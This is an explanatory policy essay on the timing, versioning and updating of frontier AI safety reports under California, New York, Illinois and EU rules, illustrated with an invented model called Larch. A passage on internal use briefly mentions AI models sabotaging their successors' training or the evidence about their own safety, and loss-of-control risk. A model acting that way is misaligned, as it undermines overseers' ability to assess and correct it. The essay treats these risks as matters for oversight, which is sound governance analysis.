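# When frontier AI safety reports should appear, and how they should be versioned, updated and withdrawn

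## Safety reports and the life of a model

In a safety report, an AI developer describes what its model can do, which dangers it tested for, what safeguards are in place and why it judged the model fit for release. Most developers call these reports system cards or model cards. They matter most for "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, because these might help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network, or might act against the wishes of the people running them.

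Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cyberattack skills, resistance to misuse, and the model's honesty. On weapons, the company concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic held that judgement "with some uncertainty", and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. In much of a safety report, the developer similarly uses tests to judge risk, then bases a release decision on that judgement.

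Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, counts the public, regulators, developers, researchers, journalists and future users among the readers of safety reports. A business that builds products on another company's model has to decide whether to buy it and what checks to add, and Clearwater, in *Unlocking AI Transparency*, expects California's new rules to give such businesses far more detail about their suppliers' risks. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes machine-readable system cards and describes how different departments could use them. Compliance staff could search a company's collection of cards for outdated entries. Operations staff could use a card during an incident, for example to return to an earlier version of the model, and procurement staff could use one to answer a customer's questionnaire.

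Others read the reports to compare them. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, went through the companies' documents for *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) and noted the pages where each company explained its tests. A commentator who reviews the cards as they appear explains in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that the review concentrates on what has changed because the cards now come so often. Legislators also use the reports indirectly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state that more openness from developers would help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better-informed decisions.

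Few of these people make their decision on the day the report appears. A buyer who signs a contract in October may be relying on a report published in May.

### The report and the framework

A safety report is different from a safety framework, which is a developer's standing policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of the twelve had defined capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protection. Nine had set out when or how often they would test. All twelve had described safeguards for released models and a way of updating the framework.

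A company's framework covers every model it builds, including future ones, while a report records how one model measured up. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the same two documents. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the developer sets its acceptable levels of risk in the framework, then uses a Model Report to justify its conclusion that a particular model stays within them. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, makes a similar distinction between a framework and a "transparency report". California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer include the contents of the transparency report in an ordinary system card.

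Companies also update their safety frameworks. In December 2025, METR listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Some months later, Samadi's paper *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* used version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, effective 26 May 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's, published on 17 April. A safety report may therefore measure a model against thresholds that the company has since rewritten.

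Some developers also publish a risk report, which covers all their models together and is not tied to a model release. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described its models and conduct as of 15 July. In its September system card for a new model, Anthropic explained how that model changed the assessment in the risk report.

### One model from training to retirement

Suppose a company builds a model called Larch. Each letter in the table stands for a snapshot, a fixed version of the model. Each snapshot has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Customers never see the letters; they ask for "Larch" and get whichever snapshot the company has assigned to that name.

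| Date | What the company does | What people are using |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November | Starts training | Nothing yet |
| 12 January | Lets fifty of its own engineers use an early snapshot | Larch-a, inside the company |
| 2–20 March | Runs the final tests | Larch-b, in the hands of testers |
| 7 April | Opens a preview to forty vetted customers | Larch-c |
| 5 May | Opens Larch to everyone and publishes the safety report | Larch-c, behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests |
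| 9 June | Replaces the weights | Larch-d, behind the same filter |
| 14 July | Relaxes the filter for questions about biology | Larch-d, behind the looser filter |
| 1 September | Lets Larch browse the web and run programs unattended for hours | Larch-d, looser filter, new tools |
| 31 March | Retires Larch | Nothing |

For ten weeks, no one uses Larch for work. Internal use, in which the company runs the model itself before any outsider has access, begins on 12 January, and engineers use it to write code on the company's systems. Internal use can have stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company required its Astra models to pass a set of alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends), then restricted their use for a time before letting staff use them more widely as coding agents.

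The March tests depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. A tester who asks a model for help with a cyberattack may get a refusal and learn nothing about its skill. So the testers may train a copy of the model not to refuse, or train it further on the kind of task being tested. They also write better prompts, connect tools such as a web browser, and give the model more computing time for each problem. METR notes that without these steps, a test can seriously underestimate a model's ability. OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, since people keep finding better methods.

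By 20 March the testers know a good deal about Larch-b, including that it refuses harmless chemistry questions, so the company trains it for another two weeks to produce Larch-c. Engineers repeat the automated tests on Larch-c in a day, but the company does not repeat the outside experts' three weeks of work. The report of 5 May combines results from both snapshots and from the copy that testers had trained not to refuse. Real reports also mix snapshots. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card on the final snapshots, but the biology and chemistry experts who probed the model by hand generally used an earlier one that had not been trained to refuse. Anthropic described that snapshot as representative.

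Release means making a model available to people outside the company, whether to everyone or to a chosen few, so Larch's first release is on 7 April. Previews like this one are common with models that have dangerous skills. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and a wider set of defenders later. Legal texts define deployment differently. California's definition of "deploy", which Counsel Stack reproduces, excludes access that a developer gives to a third party mainly for developing or evaluating the model. An early text of a 2025 bill on the New York State Senate's website also counted a developer's own use, except use reasonably required for training, development and evaluation. Under that wording, Larch's engineers might have "deployed" it in January.

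The system released to the public on 5 May includes more than a set of weights. Developers now combine safeguards built in during training with safeguards applied during use and monitoring afterwards, an approach that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A company can change any of these layers without changing the others. For instance, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for vetted users.

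Larch's later changes affect the layers one at a time. On 9 June the company replaces the weights, and anyone who requests Larch the next morning gets a snapshot that did not exist during the March testing. Whether Larch-d is a new model or an update of the old one is partly a question of naming. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Because a name can also outlast a snapshot, OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

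The July change alters the filter but not the weights. Something similar happened to Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is dated 9 June. Two days later Anthropic rewrote its description of one safeguard, which by then worked by handing the request to a different model. In September Larch gains tools that let it act for hours, where previously it answered questions. OpenAI made a comparable change with Astra when it launched "dots", always-on agents that run on the existing model.

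A retired model can stay in use after the company stops serving it. If the company had published Larch's weights for anyone to download, copies would keep running, many of them altered by their users. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a template for such cases. The developer records the model's safety properties at release and ticks a box if it expects users to train the model further.

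### What a rule has to settle

Anyone drafting a rule for Larch's report must decide what triggers the report. It could be the start of engineers' use on 12 January, the customer preview on 7 April, general release on 5 May, or a fixed calendar independent of all three. If general release is the trigger, the engineers use Larch for sixteen weeks without a report and the preview customers for four.

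A safety report's cover may also not show which version of the model was tested. The 5 May report has "Larch" on its cover, but its expert findings concern Larch-b. The public first gets Larch-c, and five weeks later gets Larch-d. A rule could require the company to name the snapshot it tested or the one it serves, or to name both and explain how they differ.

Deciding what should reopen the report is harder, because the company makes three changes in three months and some of them may not matter. Somebody has to settle how large a change must be to reopen it, and whether a new filter or tool counts in the same way as new weights. The report could also go out of date even if none of these change. Suppose that in August an outside researcher finds a way of prompting Larch-d that gets it to do something the testers had judged beyond it. One of the company's published conclusions would then no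 longer hold.

Readers also need a way to learn about changes. A procurement officer who saved the report in May won't know about a change made in September unless the company tells her or she checks again. The company could write to its customers, keep a dated list of changes beside the report, or put a new version number in the model's name.

Finally, the company can overwrite the old text, attach a supplement to it, or keep every edition online. A researcher who quoted a figure from the May edition will want to find that edition again, especially if the figure turns out to be wrong. Once Larch is no longer available, the report may be the only public account of how it behaved.

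### Who proposes the rules

Proposals come from legislatures, including California's SB 53 and a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They also come from the drafters of the EU Code, independent experts whom the European Commission appointed and whose statement the Future of Life Institute hosts. Academics contribute too. *Silent Updates* (2026), for instance, includes a scorecard on how openly AI providers name their model versions and disclose changes. Among evaluators, METR (2025) has released a template framework into the public domain, with a part on updating model reports. Watchdogs such as the Future of Life Institute press for rules by grading companies against criteria the watchdogs set. Developers sometimes argue for rules that would bind both themselves and their competitors. Anthropic publicly backed SB 53 before it became law, as Fisher Phillips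 noted in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These proposals differ considerably in how binding they are. A company that follows a voluntary norm can stop when it likes. The EU Code is also voluntary, but it is tied to a binding law, the EU's AI Act. CSET explains that regulators will presume that a company which adheres to the Code complies with the Act, while a company that stays outside must show its compliance another way. A statute applies whether or not the company agrees, usually with a penalty attached. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a developer that broke its reporting rules could owe up to $1 million for each violation, and each further day would count as a new one.

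## Reports due at or before release

In 2025, developers of frontier models mostly decided for themselves when to publish a safety report, and several released the model first.

| Model | Released | Safety report published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | n/a |
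| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

OpenAI first released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and published the system card on the day it extended the agent to cheaper plans. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had not yet published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was "experimental", and that it would publish one when the model became generally available. By then people could already use the model in the free Gemini app. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model.

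The companies may have finished testing before release and written up the results afterwards, but a business that adopted Grok 4 in its first six weeks had no model card from xAI to consult.

By 2026 the argument was now about what the reports contained. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published a system card for each. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that a watchdog had accused the company of leaving required findings out of all three cards.

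### California's deadline

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made the timing a legal requirement. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but complained that some reported too little or too inconsistently. The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes computing for the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

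Every frontier developer must put a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and must do the same when it deploys an older one that it has substantially modified. It can publish the report earlier or on the same day. A smaller developer need only give its website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It does not have to disclose any test results. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and describe the other steps it took to follow its framework.

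The report is due by the time a third party can first use the model, and the statute sets no minimum number of users. The company behind Larch, the invented model, gave forty vetted customers a preview on 7 April and published its report on 5 May. If those customers were using Larch for their own work, the report was four weeks late. If the company had given them access mainly to evaluate the model, that access would not count as deployment, and the report would be on time. In either case, the engineers' use of Larch since January would not make a report due.

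The 8 July version of the bill, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), already allowed publication "before or concurrently with" deployment. Some summaries nevertheless give the impression that legislators once wanted a stricter deadline. In September 2025, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) paraphrased the duty as publishing "before deploying", without mentioning publication at the same time.

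Legislators loosened the rules on what reports must contain between July and September. The July version required developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, while the final law requires only summaries. The final law also omits the July requirement to state how much time and access outside testers had been given before deployment. It no longer requires developers whose deployment would pose a catastrophic risk to explain why they are going ahead and what the limits of their assessments are.

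When a company publishes its report on release day, outsiders can't read it before the model is available, so a biologist who finds a flaw in the weapons testing will find it after customers have the model. A notice period would fix that. But a report published two weeks before Larch's preview would have come out on 24 March, while the company was still training the snapshot that preview customers received. The company would have had to either describe a model it was still changing or finish the model and then hold it back for two weeks.

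The same-day rule at least affects the order of work, because a large developer must have its assessment results by release day to publish them. Critics of release deadlines say this also encourages rushed testing.

California has no power under SB 53 to approve a report or to hold back a model whose report is poor. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the bargain behind the law, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies then check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. They call on California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which matters for timing because the usefulness of a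 report published on release day depends on whether someone can check it quickly.

### New York and Illinois

Two more states have adopted California's deadline almost word for word. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and endorses their general approach. It argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

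| State | In force from | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a renegotiated version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same size thresholds and two tiers of report contents as California's law. An early version of the bill treated much of a developer's own use as deployment. Under the amended act, only third-party access counts, so a developer's own use no longer makes a report due earlier.

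In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement covers who owns the company and whom to contact. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. By contrast, a developer with a late safety report faces a possible fine.

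Illinois followed on 7 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about a model easier to check. It also slightly widens the exemption from the definition of "deploy", so a developer can give outsiders access mainly for research, as well as for development or evaluation, without having to produce a report.

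Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the mandatory independent audit as one of the law's distinctive features. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the section that contains the release-date duty. The auditor would therefore have to look for late reports, whereas in California a late report is discovered only if somebody notices it.

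The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but according to Latham & Watkins some obligations, including the duty to have a safety framework, do not start until January 2028. The text sets no later start date for the duty to report at release, so that duty appears to apply from 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though they will already have one for California.

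### Europe's deadline for the regulator

In the EU's Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that has signed the Code to complete a full risk assessment and create its Model Report before it places a model on the market. Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the European AI Office access to the report by the time of market placement, without redactions unless national security law requires them.

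The company can deliver its report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. In the interim report, the company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, say what would overturn that view and describe how it decided to proceed. It must also cover anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique. The evaluation results, descriptions of safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators can come later, so the regulator may have the company's reasons for release for up to three weeks before it receives most of the supporting evidence.

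The late reports of 2025 give an idea of how generous that is. Leaving public holidays aside, Google took 16 business days to publish its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI took 17 for Deep Research and xAI took 30 for Grok 4. Google and OpenAI would only just have missed the extended deadline.

When a company updates a Model Report, it has five business days from a "confirmed" update to give the AI Office access. An update is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require, so time spent in internal review does not count toward the five days. Elsewhere the Code calls for companies to finish updates within a reasonable time, which limits the length of that review but does not set a number of days.

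None of these deadlines gives the public a right to see the reports. Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summarised version of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it sets no date for publication. The company may remove material that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

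A European regulator may therefore know far more on release day than a European customer. In California, the customer and the state start with the same public document. SB 53 requires the developer to keep redacted information for five years, but not to send the state an unredacted copy of the transparency report. California's rule is more useful to someone choosing a model, while Europe's is more useful to an official with the staff to study several hundred pages.

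### A developer's proposal

Anthropic proposed its own version of the release-date rule on 7 July 2025. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for a standard that could apply at federal, state or international level, and only to the largest developers. The accompanying two-page outline, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would require a company to publish a system card when it deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one. The card would summarise the testing, the results and the safeguards. Anthropic suggested example size thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

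Anthropic already published system cards, so the rule would have required little extra work from it. Its main argument, which doesn't depend on this, was that without a law, developers could withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful.

The outline also includes a 30-day "right to cure", which would let a company avoid a penalty by fixing a violation within that time. For a publication deadline, this is close to an extension. If the 30 days ran from release, Google could have published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 22 days late without penalty, and OpenAI could have done the same with Deep Research. Only xAI, at 42 days, would have missed the cutoff. If the 30 days ran from a warning by the attorney general, a company could wait for the warning before publishing. Anthropic's outline does not specify when the 30 days would start. SB 53's penalty section has no cure period.

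### Previews, experiments and lesser models

Google's explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a label can postpone a report. If a report is due only at "general availability", a company can call a model experimental, open it to millions of people and publish no report until it drops that label. The three state laws avoid this by defining deployment as third-party access, whatever the company calls the release.

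The exemption for access given primarily for development or evaluation leaves a narrower loophole. Every preview produces feedback, so a company might argue that it gave access mainly to get feedback. That argument would be hard to defend for a model that anybody can subscribe to, but easier for Larch's forty customers, especially if they had agreed to report faults while also using the model for paid work. Neither California nor New York explains how to weigh two purposes against each other, and Illinois also exempts access given primarily for research, which gives companies another purpose to cite.

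OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 preview shows that a company can choose to report on a preview. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI undertakes to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches", but does not specify whether a preview counts as a launch.

OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 no system card because, it said, the model wasn't at the frontier. Under SB 53 a company can't exempt a model that way, because the test is how much computing went into training it. But developers often don't disclose that figure, so if a model appears without a report, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company has broken the law or the model is below the threshold. Legislators seem to have seen this problem. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, and they told it to consider whether people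 other than the developer can verify who is covered. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### Enforcement

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only against a large developer. A frontier developer with revenues of $500 million or less must still publish a report at release, but the penalty section does not apply to it. New York's penalty clause has the same limit.

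The fines are small for a large developer. A single maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue that makes a company "large". Unlike the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, California's statute does not count each day of delay separately, though its penalty rises with the severity of the violation. If it did count each day, a report as late as Grok 4's could expose its developer to about $42 million in fines.

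The public accusations so far have come from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that supported SB 53 when it was a bill. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute concerned extra safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's older safety policy. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber risk and the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report.

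The September complaint concerned the contents of the reports. In May 2026 OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. It defines risk tiers from one to three for cyberattack, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, and its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a tier in any category. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the Midas Project counted at least three violations during the year.

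OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its work on the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices match particular legal requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cyber risk.

It is unclear how firmly OpenAI committed in May to assigning and publishing risk tiers. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it room not to assign one. It also wrote that it documents its results in a Model Report, but its promise to publish "details" of its assessments does not mention tiers. However, OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. SB 53 also requires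 a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assigned tiers, it is hard to see why a summary of the results would omit them.

The complaint is stronger for some risks than for others. For manipulation, OpenAI had said openly that its method was at an early stage and that monitoring after release might work better than testing before it. For cyberattack, the Astra card at least reports that the company gave the model its top rating on another scale. The complaint looks strongest for loss of control. OpenAI wrote in May that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk, and according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of it that could substitute for the missing tier.

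If the Attorney General took up the case and won, the three releases might cost OpenAI up to $3 million. The total could be higher if a court treated each missing category as its own violation, since the statute has no rule for counting violations. OpenAI could also avoid the same problem in future releases by rewriting its framework, as long as it published any material change within 30 days and gave a reason. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in company frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Because the law holds companies to their own promises, a developer that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones.

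## Reports on a fixed calendar and on unreleased models

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all tie their reporting deadlines to the day people outside the company first get access to a model. Critics of these deadlines want companies to report on fixed dates through the year, or some weeks after each release. They also want the reports to cover powerful models that only the company's own staff have used.

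### What goes wrong with release deadlines

The last weeks before a launch are hectic. If a missing report can delay the launch, managers will make sure somebody finishes it, even if that means less testing. The company behind Larch reduced testing in this way when it opened the preview without sending Larch-c back to the outside experts. With a later deadline for the report, the experts could have repeated their work on Larch-c.

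A report published on release day also comes late for some of the worst risks. A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. A model that acts against its developer's wishes can do damage while only the developer's engineers are using it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, places the near-term danger of sabotage mainly inside large AI companies, where models could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

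Internal models also affect how fast the field moves. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that such models speed up their work about twelvefold. METR (2026) warns that answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated, but even a far smaller speed-up would make internal models worth reporting on. A rule that applies only at release may lead companies to treat everything before release as safe.

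A reporting deadline tied to release never applies to a model that a company keeps to itself. Some critics worry that such a deadline could even encourage companies to keep models private. A company that faces weeks of assessment for each public release might use its best model only for its own research, and outsiders would then lose sight of AI progress just as it sped up. Companies earn money by releasing models, so a reporting duty alone would rarely be enough reason to keep one private, but it could be the deciding factor for a company that already had reasons to be secretive.

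Calendar deadlines also cause rushed work. Anthropic's first framework called for tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation (Anthropic, 2026). It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

A fixed calendar does not guarantee a good report. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's regularly scheduled February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. But a late report is less disruptive under a calendar, because a company that needs three more days can take them without delaying a product. If the report is due on release day, the company must postpone the launch or break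 the rule.

### Quarterly reports, or a month's grace

The simplest alternative is a quarterly report on all the models a company has released. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues proposed regular "foundation model transparency reports", drawing on the reports that social media companies publish. A company could also keep writing one report per release but have a set time, such as a month, to finish it.

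Quarterly reports can include unreleased models more easily than release-day reports can. Legislators could require a company to report on any internal model that is clearly more capable than its public ones, once staff have used it for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, they could apply this rule only above a certain level of capability. They could also let the company wait a few months, so that it doesn't have to reveal a coming product.

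A stricter rule would require a report before staff start using a model. Even some critics of release deadlines oppose this. It would make the rush worse, because engineers want to use new models as soon as the models work. The start of use would also be hard to define, since companies may use a model while still training it. And companies would fight having to tell competitors about unannounced products.

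The rules give very different dates for Larch. Suppose quarterly reports are due on the last day of March, June, September and December.

| Rule | First report on Larch due | Time since engineers began using it | Time since the customer preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | 12 January | None | Published before the preview |
| Quarterly, including internal models | 31 March | 11 weeks | Published before the preview |
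| At first outside use | 7 April | 12 weeks | None |
| Within a month of first outside use | 7 May | 16 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Quarterly, released models only | 30 June | 24 weeks | 12 weeks |

A quarterly rule can therefore require a report earlier than California's rule does, or much later, depending on whether it covers internal models. If the company could also delay disclosure by a few months to protect its product plans, the report due on 31 March would probably come after the launch.

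Another response is to audit the organisation. Auditors would examine a company's policies on when to test and what to publish, judge whether those policies suit the risks, and check whether staff follow them. Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit from 2028. Anthropic promises that, roughly once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, though the review will not judge the outcomes. An auditor could discover that a company never considered whether an internal model needed a report. But a customer deciding whether to buy Larch would still need the report.

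### How long an old report can stand in for a new one

People who use a model before its report appears are relying on the report for an earlier model. Suppose testers found that Larch's predecessor could not help anyone build a weapon. If Larch is only slightly more capable, that finding probably still holds. This inference is reasonable as long as progress is gradual and the company's safeguards are stronger than its current models require. Supporters of calendar reporting therefore want a safety buffer, meaning safeguards strong enough for the most capable model the company might plausibly train in the next several months, ideally six.

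Readers have to rely on the old report until the next one comes out. With reports every 13 weeks, the wait for a report that covers a new model can be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 13 weeks. If models arrive at random times, the average wait is 6.5 weeks. Reports also take time to write. If each report describes the company as it stood 30 days before publication, the average wait rises to nearly 11 weeks and the maximum to just over 17.

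A buffer is a set amount of progress, so it runs out sooner when progress speeds up. Six months' worth at the old pace lasts only three months if the pace doubles.

The most detailed public evidence about the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models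 from other developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks.

| Pace, compared with the earlier rate | Where the figure comes from | How long a six-month buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No acceleration | 26 weeks |
| 1.1 | METR's lowest alternative estimate | 24 weeks |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 19 weeks |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 14 weeks |
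| 2.8 | Top of METR's confidence interval | 9 weeks |

On the main estimate, the buffer outlasts the longest wait between quarterly reports by about five days. If reports also describe the company as it was 30 days earlier, the buffer runs out more than three weeks too soon. At 1.4 times the old pace, the buffer would still be long enough. Within METR's range, quarterly reporting may therefore be either adequate or too slow.

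These figures warrant some caution. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and a model's ability to help with a biological weapon may grow at a different rate from its benchmark scores. Outsiders also cannot check the whole case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But the pace could rise further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent more acceleration.

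A company could keep a slower schedule by building a larger buffer. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old pace, safeguards meant to last six months would need to allow for more than eleven months of progress at the earlier rate. The company would also have to know how large its buffer was. Anthropic's early framework called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for models trained at larger scale. In its 2024 review, Anthropic said that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not give confident predictions about buffers. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

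Frequent releases also strain the schedule. By the count of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 was its fourth in seven weeks. At that rate, a company would release about seven models a quarter. If each report were due on release day, the company would have to publish one roughly every 12 days. If each were due a month later, the company would usually have two or three unfinished. One quarterly report could cover all seven models with much less repetition, but some customers would get it after a newer model had replaced the one they bought. Some new models are only cheaper versions of others, and for those an older report may serve quite well.

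### Calendar rules in force

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report on a schedule as well as at release. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. These summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

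If Larch's developer reported at the end of each calendar quarter, the state could learn about the model on 31 March, a week before the first customers got it. If the developer persuaded the state that six months was reasonable, the summary could arrive on 30 June, eight weeks after general release. The faster schedule would give the state some warning, but the summary still cannot replace a published report because it goes to officials and not to customers or researchers.

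The EU Code adds a renewal date to the events that require an update. Under Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. The company is exempt in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed since the last report or update.
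- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an already assessed model for every systemic risk the company has identified.

For an update, the company must carry out a full risk assessment, though it can reuse earlier parts that are still appropriate. In the Model Report, it must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models, and how later versions may differ in ability and behaviour. This forecast covers the same period as the renewal cycle. If progress speeds up after the company makes its forecast, the report could go out of date well before renewal.

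Suppose Larch is among its developer's most capable models and the AI Office received its Model Report on 5 May. Without an earlier update, the renewal would be due on 5 November. The company could not call the model unchanged, because it replaced the weights in June and added tools in September. If it had updated the report on 1 September, the renewal would be due six months later, on 1 March. No renewal would be due then if Larch had not changed since that update. An unchanged model can keep its old report indefinitely unless another ground for an update arises.

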